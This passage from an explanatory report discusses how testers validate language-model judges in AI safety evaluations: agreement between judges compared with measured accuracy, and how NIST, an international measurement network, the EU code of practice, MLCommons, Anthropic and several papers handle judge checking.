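A more basic objection is that agreement between judges doesn't matter if testers measure accuracy. This is largely right for a claim about a rate. In the example, a tester with only judge A could use the 240 labels on its 100 flags and a random 140 of its 900 passes. The margin of error would be about ±2.3 points, compared with ±2.2 with both judges, so the second judge adds almost nothing to the estimate of the rate.

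A second judge helps more with finding individual harmful responses than with estimating their rate. Judge B flagged ten harmful responses that Judge A had passed, while the 140 randomly chosen passes would contain only about four. A developer who wants to fix harmful responses therefore has a reason to run both judges, but one who only wants the rate does not.

Testers can also use agreement to detect when measured accuracy no longer applies. A second judge can label responses from every new version of a model, which people can't do. If positive agreement falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the judges' error rates or the mix of responses has changed, and testers need new human labels. Steady agreement is less informative because both judges may have become worse.

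A tester who can't produce the whole report should start with human labels and add a second judge later. Agreement among the labellers still matters, because the accuracy figures depend on their labels.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Government guidance has moved towards checking judges, mostly in voluntary documents. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as preliminary guidance for developers, deployers and outside testers. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft suggests that testers consider reporting results for individual test items as well as totals, and asks them to qualify their claims. Readers need the labels for individual items to build the two-by-two table.

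The most specific advice on judges comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to validate a language-model judge against human judgments on a representative sample. It says they may also use several judges, compute their agreement and apply prediction-powered inference. It asks them to keep the judges' logs and report uncertainty.

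This covers much of the minimum report, but the guidance is mainly for capability tests and excludes automated refusal tests. For a safety test, its sampling advice would need to change so that the sample includes enough harmful responses. The guidance also leaves open which practices testers with little money should prioritize.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets broader conditions. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a harmful-compliance rate, these can reasonably be read as requiring human labels, test responses like those in real use, and repeat runs. But the terms are too broad to settle how much evidence is enough.

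In a six-judge study commissioned by Canada's AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend publishing both raw and chance-corrected agreement and warn that adding judges can add variability instead of reliability. They also suggest considering how consistent judges are with one another when choosing a panel. That could be risky, because the most consistent judges may share the most mistakes.

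The benchmark organization MLCommons publishes safety grades for chat models under the name AILuminate, using a judge it built by combining and fine-tuning several open safety models. *AILuminate*, the report that introduced version 1.0, describes a five-level scale from "Poor" to "Excellent" and lists uncertainty about the judge among the method's limitations. Changing a few labels is less likely to change a broad grade than a precise percentage, but a model near a boundary can still move to a different grade. The error rates that MLCommons published for its jailbreak judge are more useful for checking such a result.

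Anthropic had its policy experts review the transcripts behind Claude Opus 4.7's safety scores for longer conversations and describe the model's strengths and weaknesses. Like OpenAI's investigation of the hate score, this kind of review can uncover problems that a percentage doesn't show. If the experts also labeled each transcript harmful or harmless before seeing the judge's verdict, Anthropic could use their labels to calculate the judge's error rates.

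*ForesightSafety-SAGE* treats agreement mostly above 0.85 among its four judges as a sign that they are stable and reliable. Whether such agreement supports that conclusion depends on how often the attacks succeeded.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) takes a more cautious approach that other testers could copy with almost no extra work. It compares a small language-model judge with the author's labels on 54 responses, and next to each agreement figure it gives the score a judge would get by always choosing the most common label. For most types of label, the language-model judge did about as well as this baseline. The paper calls this a negative result and advises against using the judge for grading.
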